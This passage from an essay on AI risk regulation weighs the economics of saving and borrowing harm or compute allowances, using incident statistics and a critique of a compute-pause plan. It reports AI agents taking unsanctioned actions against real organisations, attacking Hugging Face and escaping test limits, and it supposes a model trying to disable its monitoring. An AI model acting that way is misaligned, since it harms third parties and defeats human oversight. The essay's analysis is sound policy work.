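Suppose the regulator knows that the industry causes 2 incidents a year on average, and that they happen independently. Five or more incidents will then occur in about one year in 19 by chance alone, and developers can cover such a year with allowances saved in quieter ones. But if the regulator has only guessed that the rate is 2, five incidents may be bad luck or a sign that the guess was too low. If the rate is really 4, the industry will cause about 40 incidents in ten years instead of 20, and developers can't cover the difference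 by saving or borrowing allowances, because the regulator has set the wrong cap.

### How little a short record shows

Statisticians usually describe rare, independent events with the Poisson distribution. If the rate is *λ* incidents a year, the chance of a year without incidents is *e*^(−*λ*). At a rate of 3, this chance is 5 percent, so after one year without incidents the regulator can say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 a year. Ten such years would lower the bound to 0.3. The regulator would need about 300 to show that the chance of a disaster was below 1 percent a year. Five developers operating for 60 years would provide 300 years of records, but the regulator could pool them this way only if the developers were all equally dangerous.

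A few incidents give only a rough estimate of the rate. After three in one year, the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 incidents per year, a 14-fold range.

The regulator can do better by combining the record with its earlier beliefs. A convenient method is to describe those beliefs with a Gamma distribution, a curve over possible rates with two settings, *a* and *b*. They work as if the regulator had already seen *a* incidents in *b* years. After *n* further incidents in *t* years, the best estimate is:

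*mean rate* = (*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so the regulator starts with an estimate of 2 incidents a year. If there are five incidents in the first year, the estimate rises to 7/2 = 3.5. The regulator is still very unsure, since the 95 percent range is now roughly 1.4 to 6.5. A first year with no incidents would have halved the estimate to 1.

The updated estimate depends heavily on the regulator's starting beliefs. A more confident regulator, with *a* at 20 and *b* at 10, also starts with an estimate of 2 incidents a year, but five incidents raise it only to about 2.3.

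Saving and borrowing allowances works better against random variation between years than against uncertainty about the incident rate. Good and bad years partly cancel out, but an error in the estimated rate pushes the total in the same direction every year. If the rate is known to be 2 incidents a year, the standard deviation of the ten-year total is about 4.5 incidents. Under the less confident regulator's initial beliefs, it is about 14.8.

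### The incidents of 2026

The most complete count comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs of a security test. The results differ sharply between models:

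| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

These intervals assume that the runs were independent, which is doubtful. If chance had scattered 19 separate actions over 122 runs, they would have landed in 17 or 18 runs, but they occurred in only 10. AISI says that the 19 were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. Agents in some runs also built on what other agents had left behind. The real uncertainty is therefore greater than the table shows, and a regulator that counted 19 incidents would be far too sure of its estimate.

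AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The July rate may not apply even to AISI's own later tests, because in October its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported tighter controls on internet access and live monitoring of tests.

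Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) provides a second count with a known number of runs. The company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. Four of the six runs affected the same organization. With three incidents, the interval for the rate is about 0.4 to 6 per 100,000 runs. The share of runs affected was roughly 1,900 times smaller than in AISI's test, but AISI had given its models internet access, which Anthropic had meant to prevent. A regulator cannot use either figure to predict how many incidents a year of ordinary use would produce.

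#### Late discoveries

Incidents can also take a long time to surface:

| | When it happened | When the developer or tester found out | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April onwards | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |

The OpenAI dates come from the company's technical report, as summarized in OhmyNews' *먹지도 자지도 않는 해커, 혼자 취약점 찾아 공격하는 AI*. OpenAI noticed warning signs on 27 June and 5 July but did not grasp their importance. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were involved. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

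Delays make the latest year look safer than it was. If every incident takes three months to surface, a count at the end of December covers only the first nine months of the year. In the earlier example, five known incidents in those nine months would raise the estimate to 7/1.75 = 4 instead of 3.5.

#### Counts without a denominator

Other disclosures are harder to turn into a rate. On 4 August, OpenAI reported that its models had also reached the internet during tests by an outside firm, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* reported similar behavior by Meta's AI that month.

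On 20 October, about 40 agents, reportedly using Google's models, tried to get into the systems of Epoch AI, a research organization. The attempt became public on 16 November, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), which relays another outlet's report. An outside research firm was running the agents, and Epoch AI could not confirm which model they used. A regulator would have to decide whether Google or the research firm should give up allowances.

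In late November, Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* mentioned more than 24 internal posts at Meta about unprompted actions by its Muse agent. It also said that two xAI agents tried 31 times in five days to open apps on employees' accounts at a security company. We can't tell whether these counts are high without knowing how many people used the agents and for how long.

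The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from what most people would call a single attack. California alleges in a lawsuit filed on 16 November that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of its agents but told investigators of more than 80, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegations, and the figure of 80 is not a count of successful attacks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the same cases more loosely, as episodes in which models behaved unexpectedly.

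This choice can reverse the regulator's conclusion. If the five incidents in the earlier example all came from one flaw, the regulator might count them as one event. Its estimate would then fall from 2 to 1.5 instead of rising to 3.5.

The number of reported incidents also depends on how hard people look for them. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, and ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) describes other companies coming forward after the Hugging Face attack. Reports may rise while the true rate stays the same. Five reported incidents could mean a rate of 5 with perfect detection, or a rate of 15 if two-thirds of incidents go unnoticed. The regulator could not tell these cases apart by collecting more reports of the same kind. It would need to know what share of incidents developers miss, and staging incidents to see how many they detect could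 help it estimate that share.

### What a higher rate does to a saved allowance

If an allowance covers one unit of recorded harm, it still covers one unit after the regulator revises its estimate of the incident rate. But the cap may now be very hard to meet. Suppose the cap allows 2 incidents a year and the true rate is 3.5. Developers who go on as before will exceed the cap by an average of 1.5 incidents a year. If they may borrow up to one year's supply of allowances to cover the excess, they will typically reach the borrowing limit in the second year.

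If an allowance covers compute or estimated risk, revising the estimated incident rate changes the expected harm per allowance. Suppose the regulator issues 20 compute allowances a year and expects 2 incidents from them, or 0.1 per allowance. If its estimate rises to 3.5 incidents, the expected number per allowance rises 75 percent, to 0.175. The increase also applies to allowances that developers banked before the revision. To get back to 2 expected incidents a year, the regulator would have to cut total use to about 11.4 allowances a year.

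Borrowing can make the adjustment harder. If the developers borrowed 4 allowances during the bad year, they expected to have 16 left after repaying them from the next year's 20. If the cap is cut to 11.4, they have only 7.4 left. Developers are most likely to be in debt just when bad news about the incident rate makes allowances scarce.

### Promising a total too early

Letting firms save and borrow allowances can be worse than allowing neither if the regulator fixes the total before learning about the danger. Tarui (2002), in *Intertemporal Permit Trading for Stock Pollutants with Uncertainty*, shows this for a pollutant that accumulates over two periods, when nobody knows in advance how much of the first period's pollution will remain in the second.

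When firms can't save or borrow permits, the regulator in his model waits to see how much pollution remains and then issues the right number of second-period permits. When firms can, the regulator has to announce at the start the total for the two periods and the exchange rate between first- and second-period permits. Second-period pollution is then the same whether the news is good or bad. This is never better than issuing separate permits for each period, and it is worse whenever the news would have changed the best number of permits.

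Suppose A and B plan for 10 units of harm each. As before, preventing one more unit costs each of them 100, and this cost rises by 10 with each further unit. After the first year, the regulator learns that a unit does either 80 or 120 of damage, with equal chances. If it is free to choose, it issues 24 allowances for the second year when the damage is 80 and 16 when it is 120. If it has promised 40 allowances over the two years, the developers together use 20 each year. The promise then makes society 40 worse off in the second year at either damage level.

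The comparison puts saving at a disadvantage because Tarui lets the regulator revise only when firms can't save. His model also has no fines, so it leaves out the enforcement costs of 100 a year that saving and borrowing avoided in the earlier example. A regulator facing both problems would still gain from allowing saving and borrowing if the promise cost 40 a year. But if damage could be 60 or 140, the promise would cost 160 a year, and yearly allowances would be better.

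Tarui also shows that saving and borrowing can be fully efficient if the regulator may change the number of second-period permits after the news arrives and sets the exchange rate correctly, and if firms correctly foresee how it will respond to each kind of news. He notes that a permit then becomes a risky asset. His formal result concerns pollution that accumulates unpredictably, but he says it also holds when the regulator gradually learns how much damage to expect, which is closer to an AI regulator's position.

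### Changing new allowances instead of old ones

The regulator can correct the total without touching saved allowances. Lintunen and Kuusela (2015), in *Optimal Management of Markets for Bankable Emission Permits*, look for the best way to do this when firms can save but not borrow. The regulator first decides how many allowances should be available for the coming year and then subtracts those that firms have saved:

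*new allowances* = *desired total* − *saved allowances*

If the desired total is 11.4 and developers hold 10 saved allowances, the regulator issues 1.4 new ones. If they held 15, it would have to buy back 3.6. Lintunen and Kuusela expect that firms under their rule would never save enough to require a buy-back, but a sudden rise in the estimated incident rate could still require one.

This rule gives firms more reason to save allowances. Normally, a large stock of saved allowances makes next year's allowances cheaper. Under the rule, the regulator offsets the stock one for one, so the expected price stays up.

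With few developers, however, the offset may look unfair. If A saves 10 allowances and the regulator responds by giving A and B 5 fewer new ones each, B loses 5 because A saved. Auctioning new allowances would avoid this, since no developer would expect free ones.

More seriously, the rule can remove saving's protection against bad luck. In the earlier example of harm allowances with a cap of 20 and shared luck, developers cause 16 units of harm in a good year and save 4 allowances. The regulator then issues only 16 for the next year, so the total is 20 again. If that year is bad and they cause 24 units, they are 4 allowances short, just as they would have been without saving. Lintunen and Kuusela avoid this problem because firms in their model learn of any surprise before choosing their emissions, so they can always stay within the cap. The surprises concern market conditions such as costs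 and demand, not harm. An AI regulator should adjust the number of allowances it issues only for changes in the estimated incident rate, not for allowances that developers saved through good luck.

#### A partial correction

Gerlagh and Heijmans (2018), in *Regulating Stock Externalities*, propose a milder rule for carbon dioxide. A firm can still use each saved allowance for one tonne, but the total number of allowances changes with how many firms use in the first period. If they use one fewer than planned, second-period use may rise by only *δ*. The best value is:

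*δ* = (*b* − *α*(*b* + 2*c*)) / ((*b* + 2*c*) − *αb*)

Here *b* is how quickly the damage from one more unit rises, and 2*c* is how quickly the value of one more unit to firms falls. *α* is the share of this year's surprise in market conditions that carries over to next year. Under ordinary saving, *δ* is 1 and the total stays fixed.

If *b* equals *c* and *α* is zero, *δ* is one-third. If developers use 3 fewer allowances than planned this year, they save 3, but the regulator issues 2 fewer next year, so total use next year rises by only 1. If surprises are equally large in both years, Gerlagh and Heijmans's formulas imply that the rule reduces the cost of imperfect information by a quarter compared with ordinary saving. The regulator also has no reason to abandon the rule later, because it would choose the same number of allowances given what it then knows.

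Europe has adopted a cruder version of this. Gerlagh and Wan (2018), in *Optimal Stabilization in an Emission Permits Market*, report that firms in the EU carbon market had built up a surplus of allowances for more than 2 billion tonnes since 2009. Under a reform due to start in 2019, the EU would withhold allowances equal to 12 to 24 percent of the surplus from its auctions each year and place them in a reserve. A further change, announced in 2017, would cancel allowances in the reserve above the number auctioned in the previous year, so more saving in the early years would reduce the total number of allowances.

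An AI regulator could copy the method, but should not use a surplus as the trigger for cancelling allowances. In a carbon market, a surplus suggests that firms need fewer allowances than expected, so the regulator can tighten the cap cheaply. Gerlagh and Heijmans explicitly set aside uncertainty about the harm. If allowances cover recorded harm, a surplus may just mean that there were few incidents, which is mild evidence that AI is safer than the regulator feared. Cancelling allowances would then move the cap in the wrong direction. The regulator should base its corrections on the estimated incident rate, and use the size of the surplus only to calculate how many new allowances it must withhold.

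### Who pays for the correction

In the compute example, suppose developers have 10 saved allowances and expect 20 new ones when the estimate rises by 75 percent. The regulator could respond in several ways. The table assumes that developers use all their allowances next year.

| Response | Compute covered, in original units | Expected incidents | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 30 | 5.25 | The public |
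| Reduce saved allowances to 57% of their value | 25.7 | 4.5 | Developers that saved |
| Reduce all allowances to 57% of their value | 17.1 | 3 | All developers |
| Honour saved allowances and issue 1.4 new ones | 11.4 | 2 | Developers that need new allowances |

If developers fear that the regulator will reduce only saved allowances, they will save less. In the earlier examples, an allowance saved for next year was worth 95. With a one-in-four chance of losing 43 percent of its value, it is worth about 85. In a year with allowances to spare, a developer would then no longer buy a safeguard that costs 90 and saves one allowance. Some developers would also rush to use their allowances before the next revision, which could increase activity just as the regulator was becoming worried.

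Reducing every allowance by the same proportion need not make owners worse off. Suppose the expected harm from a unit of compute rises from 100 to 175, and the regulator resets the cap so that the price of covering a unit rises to match. An old allowance now covers only 57 percent of a unit, but covering a full unit costs 175, so the allowance is still worth 100. If the regulator instead honours old allowances in full, their owners gain 75 per allowance from the news that AI is more dangerous.

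If the regulator's starting beliefs are reasonable, good and bad news balance out over time, so owners should not expect to lose from honest revisions on average. But officials may tighten the cap quickly after a frightening incident and loosen it slowly after a quiet year, and owners would then be right to expect a loss. The regulator could reduce this fear by publishing its rule in advance, including how it counts incident clusters and late discoveries.

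Basing the cap on reported incidents also gives all developers a new reason to hide them. A sixth incident in the first year would have raised the estimate from 3.5 to 4 and lowered the cap from 11.4 to 10 allowances. At 100 per allowance, the lower cap would cost A and B about 71 each in the next year alone, even if the incident itself used up no allowance. If the fine for a false report were 300, the regulator would have to audit with a probability of at least 19 percent to deter either developer from hiding the incident.

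The regulator could make its revisions more predictable by limiting how far the cap can move in a year. With a limit of 20 percent, the cap would fall from 20 to 16, then to 12.8, and reach 11.4 in the third year. Developers would have more time to adjust their plans than under an immediate cut, but the public would face about one additional expected incident. That may be acceptable if a typical incident is a break-in whose damage the victim can repair, but not if it could kill many people.

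## What if harm is irreversible, or saved compute grows more powerful?

If developer B causes 2 units more harm than its allowance covers this year and 2 units less next year, its account returns to zero. This is fair to the public only if a unit does the same damage in both years and next year's restraint makes up for this year's excess. Compute allowances also require that a unit of compute be no more dangerous when the developer uses it than when the developer saved the allowance.

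### When the harm happens

Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, find that when firms can save and borrow permits freely, interest in many cases leads them to do more damage than is best for society in the early years and less later.

Suppose A and B share 400 allowances for 20 years, which they can save or borrow one for one, and the interest rate is 5 percent. As before, preventing one more unit of harm costs each developer 100 when it plans for 10 units a year, and this cost rises by 10 with each further unit prevented. The price of an allowance then starts at about 60 and climbs to about 153. The developers cause 28 units of harm in the first year and 9 in the last. Total harm is 400 units, as it would be at a steady 20 a year, but more of it comes early.

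In today's money, the delay saves the developers about 990. If each unit does 100 of damage, the delay costs the public about 1,980, because people suffer the damage sooner. The developers have found the cheapest way to stay within the total, but society is worse off by about 990. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Kling and Rubin suggested that such a scheme could even be worse than no regulation.

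Bunching makes the result worse when damage rises steeply. If doubling the number of attacks on hospitals in one year quadruples the damage, the path from 28 units down to 9 does about 8 percent more damage over the 20 years than a steady 20 units, even before accounting for interest.

#### Choosing the exchange rate

Kling and Rubin's remedy was to pay interest on saved allowances. Akao and Managi (2007), in *A Tradable Permit System in an Intertemporal Economy*, derive a more general rule:

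*yearly return on a saved allowance* = *interest rate* − *growth rate of the damage from one more unit*

If the damage from a unit stays the same, the return should be 5 percent, as Kling and Rubin proposed. If the damage grows by 5 percent a year, the return should be zero, which is ordinary one-for-one saving. If it grows by 8 percent, saved allowances should shrink by 3 percent a year. One-for-one saving is also right when only the total over the whole period matters.

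To apply the rule, the regulator has to know in advance how interest rates and damage will develop over the life of the scheme. A tax requires only an estimate of today's damage, and Akao and Managi think this difference removes much of the appeal of permits that firms can save. They also try to let the market set the return, using a permit bank that keeps each firm's account in money. If firm A deposits 2 allowances at a price of 100, its balance is 200. After a year the balance grows to 210, and A can buy back as many allowances as 210 will buy at the new price. These rules can lead to the best outcome or to worse ones, and the regulator can't tell in advance which it will get.

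Some harm lasts for years. If criminals steal a model, they can keep using it until better defences make it useless. According to Hasegawa and Salant, Leiby and Rubin value such harm by adding up all its future damage, discounted for both interest and the rate at which the harm fades. Suppose a theft does 10 of damage in its first year. If the damage fades by 5 percent a year and interest is 5 percent, the theft costs the public about 10/(0.05 + 0.05) = 100 in today's money. If it never fades, the cost is 10/0.05 = 200. An allowance scheme that closes after 20 years also has to count the damage that continues after it closes, or developers will take too little care in the final years.

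#### When firms know more than the regulator

Kling and Rubin assume that everyone knows the costs. Feng and Zhao ask whether saving is worthwhile when firms' costs vary and the regulator can't observe them. If the cost of prevention rises more steeply than the damage from extra pollution, an exchange rate of one plus the interest rate is better than no saving. One-for-one saving can also be better than none. Which of the two rates is better depends on how cost shocks are related over time and on how quickly costs and damage rise. A regulator therefore can't assume that 1.05 is the right rate just because the interest rate is 5 percent.

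In a later version of the paper, Feng and Zhao conclude that uncertainty alone doesn't justify saving allowances. Saving helps because firms know things about their costs that the regulator doesn't. If the regulator knew as much, it could issue the right number of allowances each year. Feng and Zhao weigh this information effect against an externality effect, which arises because firms choose when to pollute without considering the damage. The exchange rate adds a third effect. At a rate of 1.05, 100 saved allowances become 105, so saving raises the total pollution allowed.

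AI developers surely know more than a regulator about what their safeguards will cost next year, which is a reason to let them bank allowances. The externality effect is more worrying for harms that get much worse when they happen at the same time.

### Compute that gains power while it waits

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods that let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Researchers express it as growth in effective compute, which is the amount of compute the old methods would have needed to do the same work. The rate is hard to estimate because it depends on which abilities one measures, and because some methods help only large training runs. Threefold growth a year can serve as a moderate case and sixfold as a fast one.

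If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year, compute saved for *t* years does this much work:

*effective compute* = *units of compute* × *g*^*t*

At threefold growth, a unit saved for two years does the work of nine. At sixfold growth, it does the work of 36. To cancel this out, the regulator has to divide every saved allowance by *g* each year, which is a yearly discount of 1 − 1/*g*:

| Growth in efficiency per year | Work done by one unit saved for two years | Yearly discount that cancels the growth |
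|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 4 units | 50% |
| Threefold | 9 units | 67% |
| Sixfold | 36 units | 83% |

Suppose the regulator issues 20 compute allowances a year and efficiency triples each year. If developers use their allowances at once, they get 20, then 60, then 180 units of effective compute, or 260 over three years. If they save all 60 allowances for the third year without a discount, they get 60 × 9 = 540. With the 67 percent annual discount, the 40 allowances saved from the first two years shrink to about 8.9, and the total is 260 again.

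With the discount, saving allowances no longer adds effective compute, but effective compute still grows ninefold between the first year and the third. To keep it at 20 units a year, the regulator would also have to cut the number of new allowances to 6.7 in the second year and 2.2 in the third. The regulator could more simply define an allowance as one unit of effective compute and publish a new conversion rate each year. New and saved allowances would then lose value at the same rate, so developers that saved would have no special reason to complain.

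Interest makes little difference here. If danger triples along with effective compute, the reasoning behind Akao and Managi's rule gives an exchange rate of 1.05/3, or 0.35, compared with 0.33 without interest.

A mistake about *g* matters much more. Suppose the regulator assumes threefold growth a year and the true rate is sixfold. An allowance saved for two years shrinks to a ninth of its size, but each remaining unit does as much as 36 units do today, so saving quadruples the allowance's power. If the regulator assumes sixfold growth and the true rate is threefold, the saved allowance keeps only a quarter of its power. When developers can only save, the regulator can therefore be cautious by assuming fast growth. For borrowing, the cautious assumption is slow growth. At an assumed sixfold rate, a developer could use 36 allowances today and repay one in two years. If the true rate is threefold,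 the repaid allowance is worth only 9 of today's units, so the loan adds 27 units of effective compute.

Allowances for recorded harm avoid the problem of saved compute growing more powerful. If an AI system disables a hospital's computers, the harm uses up the same number of allowances whether the system was cheap or expensive to train.

Even effective compute does not measure risk. A developer might use it for safety training, or to build a model that very few people can use. If efficiency triples each year but better defences halve the damage that each unit of effective compute can do, the danger of a saved allowance grows by only 50 percent a year, and an annual discount of about a third is enough. But a small gain in efficiency could also give a model an ability that nobody has a defence against, and a discount based on effective compute would then be far too small.

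### Five years of savings in one training run

Suppose a developer receives 10 compute allowances a year. It can train one 10-unit model each year for five years, or save all its allowances and train one 50-unit model. To isolate the effect of size, assume training methods don't improve. If danger is proportional to compute, the two plans are equally dangerous.

Suppose instead that the chance of a catastrophe rises with the square of compute, and is 0.1 percent for a run of 10 units. Five such runs have a combined chance of about 0.5 percent. The run of 50 units has a chance of 2.5 percent, five times as high, although both plans use 50 allowances. If the chance rose with the cube of compute, the large run would be 25 times as dangerous as the five small ones together.

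The five yearly runs also give the developer and the regulator time to learn. If the second model tries to disable its monitoring, they can stop before training the third, while a developer that goes straight to a 50-unit run gets no such warning.

Concentration isn't always worse. If the main danger is theft, and thieves are equally likely to steal any model whatever its size, then one model gives them fewer opportunities than five. But people who worry about frontier AI in particular usually assume the largest models are the most dangerous, and one-for-one saving would let a developer build a much larger model than the yearly cap seems to allow.

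### The dry tinder objection

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organization Forethought, criticizes Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for slowing AI, for letting capacity build up in a similar way. It calls this capacity "dry tinder" and compares the plan to a city that stops a fire at its gates while filling its streets with wooden buildings.

Under the plan, countries pause most software progress from about 2030 but keep building chips. Forethought estimates that total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software speeds up further improvement. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make this process about five times as fast. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would therefore be 5 × 5 = 25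 times as fast as it would have been without the plan. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast. A process that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

Algorithms accumulate as well. Companies have to publish their new methods, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. More and more countries and companies would have enough compute to try this, and each would be tempted to act first if it suspected the others.

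How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. Forethought says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, speeding it up adds little risk. But if limited compute would otherwise have prevented one and the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the extra chips could make things much worse.

#### The reply

Plan A relies mainly on the threat of destruction. The AI Futures Project writes that humanity "intentionally enters a regime of mutually assured compute destruction". As Forethought describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and American chips would need regular coded messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada on the same terms. A reply under thezvi's post, apparently from one of the plan's authors, adds that a secret project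 using illegal chips would struggle to stay hidden.

Forethought doubts that the threat would work. If an intelligence explosion takes less than a day, inspectors who need two days to notice it would be too late. The country that broke the agreement might also copy its models elsewhere before anyone destroyed its data centres. Most of all, Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody fires, but here a government would have to attack and then lose its own data centres in return. To stop the other side from quickly rebuilding, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. As a possible fix, Forethought suggests having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval.

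Forethought's alternative is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. This has drawbacks, since better software leaks more easily than chips do, and larger models that reason in readable language are probably safer than smaller ones that don't. But governments could build more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy trillions of dollars' worth of chips once they were built. Forethought therefore leans towards starting with software, though it is sympathetic to Plan A as a whole.

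#### How far it applies to allowances

A saved allowance is much easier to get rid of than a data centre, because the regulator can cancel it in the registry. It is also useless if the scheme collapses, because developers could then train whatever they liked without allowances, and only their chips and algorithms would matter. In Plan A, companies need an allowance before they build a machine, so a saved allowance would represent a chip or robot that doesn't yet exist. Letting companies save these allowances would therefore mean fewer machines that could be used dangerously, at least until companies used the allowances to build them.

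The objection is stronger when a scheme limits training compute and continues to operate. A developer with five years of saved allowances may legally carry out a very large training run, but it still needs enough chips. If its own chips can perform only 12 units of training a year, it has to rent more to use 50 in a year. A developer that plans such a run therefore has a reason to build spare data centres, which could allow a sudden surge in training if the scheme later failed.

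Owners of saved allowances would also fight to keep them. A regulator can introduce saving later if the first years go well, but ending it would mean cancelling property that developers had paid for. As in Forethought's comparison of chips and software, this favours starting with the option that is easier to change, which here means not allowing saving.

### Debts that nobody can repay

A single bad year can leave a developer with a debt that it can't pay. Suppose an allowance costs 100 and B owns assets worth 20,000. B's systems cause 1,000 units of harm in a year when it holds 10 allowances, so it has to buy another 990 for 99,000. It can afford only 200. The other 790 units will remain uncovered whatever the borrowing rules say. From then on, B has no financial reason to prevent further harm, because that harm would only add to a debt B already can't pay.

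Economic models often assume this problem away. Akao and Managi impose a no-Ponzi condition, which prevents a firm from covering old debts with new ones forever. They point out that without it, a firm could pollute as much as it liked. A real regulator has to enforce this condition against companies that may be insolvent, or so important that the government would rather cancel their debts than let them fail.

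Even a rich developer can't make up for some kinds of harm. If an AI system causes 10 deaths this year and its developer prevents 10 next year, the account balances, but the first 10 people are still dead. Society sometimes accepts this kind of trade-off, for example when it decides how much to spend on safer roads, but only because the number of deaths each year is small compared with the population. A catastrophe that destroyed a country, or humanity, could not be offset in a later year.

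Average harm is also a poor measure of the chance of such an event. The developer in the earlier example with a 1 percent chance each year of causing 1,000 units of harm averages 10 units a year. Over 20 years, it has an 18 percent chance of at least one disaster. If it avoids one, it will have recorded no harm and, with 10 new allowances a year, could have saved 200 allowances, even though its annual risk stayed the same.

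Allowances for estimated risk do better in principle. If each allowance accurately represents a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, 50 allowances can't add up to more than a 5 percent chance, whether developers use them in one year or over five. But if the evaluators have underestimated the danger tenfold, the chance could be as high as 50 percent, and the catastrophe might be the first sign of the mistake.

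### Limits on saving, borrowing and single runs

Akao and Managi apply the economist Jan Tinbergen's principle that a policy needs at least as many instruments as objectives. An exchange rate can correct for the timing of harm or the growing power of saved compute, but it can't also control the size of each training run. Suppose five developers each receive 10 compute allowances a year and save as many as they can. The table shows the largest run one of them could carry out in the fifth year, first with its own allowances and then after buying everyone else's.

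| Rule | Own allowances | All five developers' allowances |
|---|---|---|
| No saving | 10 | 50 |
| One-for-one saving | 50 | 250 |
| Saving with 5 percent interest | 55 | 276 |
| Saving with a 67 percent yearly discount | 15 | 75 |
| Each developer may use or sell at most 5 saved allowances a year | 15 | 75 |
| One-for-one saving, with a ceiling of 20 units per run | 20 | 20 |

Kling and Rubin's interest payments make the largest training run slightly larger, while the discount for algorithmic progress shrinks it almost to a single year's supply. A regulator that applied the discount might therefore not need a separate withdrawal limit. But neither rule prevents one developer from buying the others' allowances, which would let it train a model five times as large as its own allowances permit, even if it had saved none.

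Only a ceiling on single runs deals with both saving and trade. The regulator would have to apply it to all the training a model receives over its lifetime. Otherwise, a developer could train a model with 20 units one year and add another 20 the next. The regulator would also have to lower the ceiling as methods improved. If methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 20 units next year will achieve as much as a run of 60 today. A ceiling would also block large runs that are safe, so the regulator might allow exceptions after a detailed review.

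For recorded harm, a withdrawal limit can let developers use saved allowances to cover bad luck without letting them save up for something dangerous. In the earlier examples, common bad luck left each developer 2 allowances short. A limit of 5 a year covers that shortfall but doesn't let a developer use ten years of savings on one reckless project. The limit would work less well for rare, severe accidents, because a developer that needed 50 allowances after a single incident could use only 5 of those it had saved for that purpose.

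#### Collateral, or no borrowing

A regulator could lend allowances only to developers that put up collateral. Suppose B borrows 4 allowances when the price is 100 and deposits 800. If B fails, the regulator can use the deposit to buy 4 replacements as long as the price is no higher than 200. If nobody has any to sell, it can issue 4 fewer allowances the following year and use the deposit to compensate the other developers. At 5 percent interest, the deposit costs B at most 40 a year. If B couldn't borrow and the fine were 200 per allowance, it would pay 800 in fines.

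Collateral works for small debts, but a developer that could deposit enough to cover 1,000 units of harm wouldn't need to borrow, and a small company might be unable to cover even 800. The deposit also can't undo irreversible harm.

Saving without borrowing avoids default altogether. If a developer with saved allowances goes bankrupt, its creditors can sell them, and no harm remains uncovered. Saving alone also removed more than 70 percent of the fines in the earlier simulation of ordinary bad luck. It can soften unexpected costs too, as Fell and colleagues show. If developers are sure that their savings will last for *s* years after this one, the price moves by only:

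*change in price* = *change in cost* / (1 + *s*)

With savings that will last four more years, an increase of 20 in the cost of prevention raises the price by 4. This ignores interest and assumes the increase lasts only one year. If it is permanent, developers gain nothing by waiting, and the price rises by the full 20. Once the savings run out, a developer is nearly as exposed as it would be under a yearly limit. A regulator may reasonably accept this in return for never having to collect a debt from a failing company.

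#### A prohibition that allowances can't override

None of these rules makes it safe to sell the right to risk a catastrophe. The regulator could instead prohibit some actions outright, such as releasing a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A developer couldn't avoid the prohibition by saving or buying allowances. The Pacific whiting fishery's fixed limit on salmon is similar, except that the fishery can count salmon until it reaches the limit, while an AI regulator has to act before the first catastrophe.

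The regulator will therefore have to rely on evaluators' forecasts and will sometimes be wrong. A mistaken prohibition delays a useful model but can be lifted when better evidence arrives, whereas a mistaken approval may be impossible to correct. Suppose that delaying a safe model causes the public a loss of 1,000, while a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1 million. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is greater than 0.1 percent. If the chance is 2.5 percent, as for the 50-unit run above, the expected loss from going ahead is 25,000.

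The regulator could not learn from experience whether a model met the 0.1 percent standard. Just as ruling out a 1 percent risk would take about 300 years without an incident, confirming the standard would take about 3,000 releases of equally dangerous models without a catastrophe. The prohibition would therefore have to rely on tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold up, which developers would have to pass no matter how many allowances they had saved.
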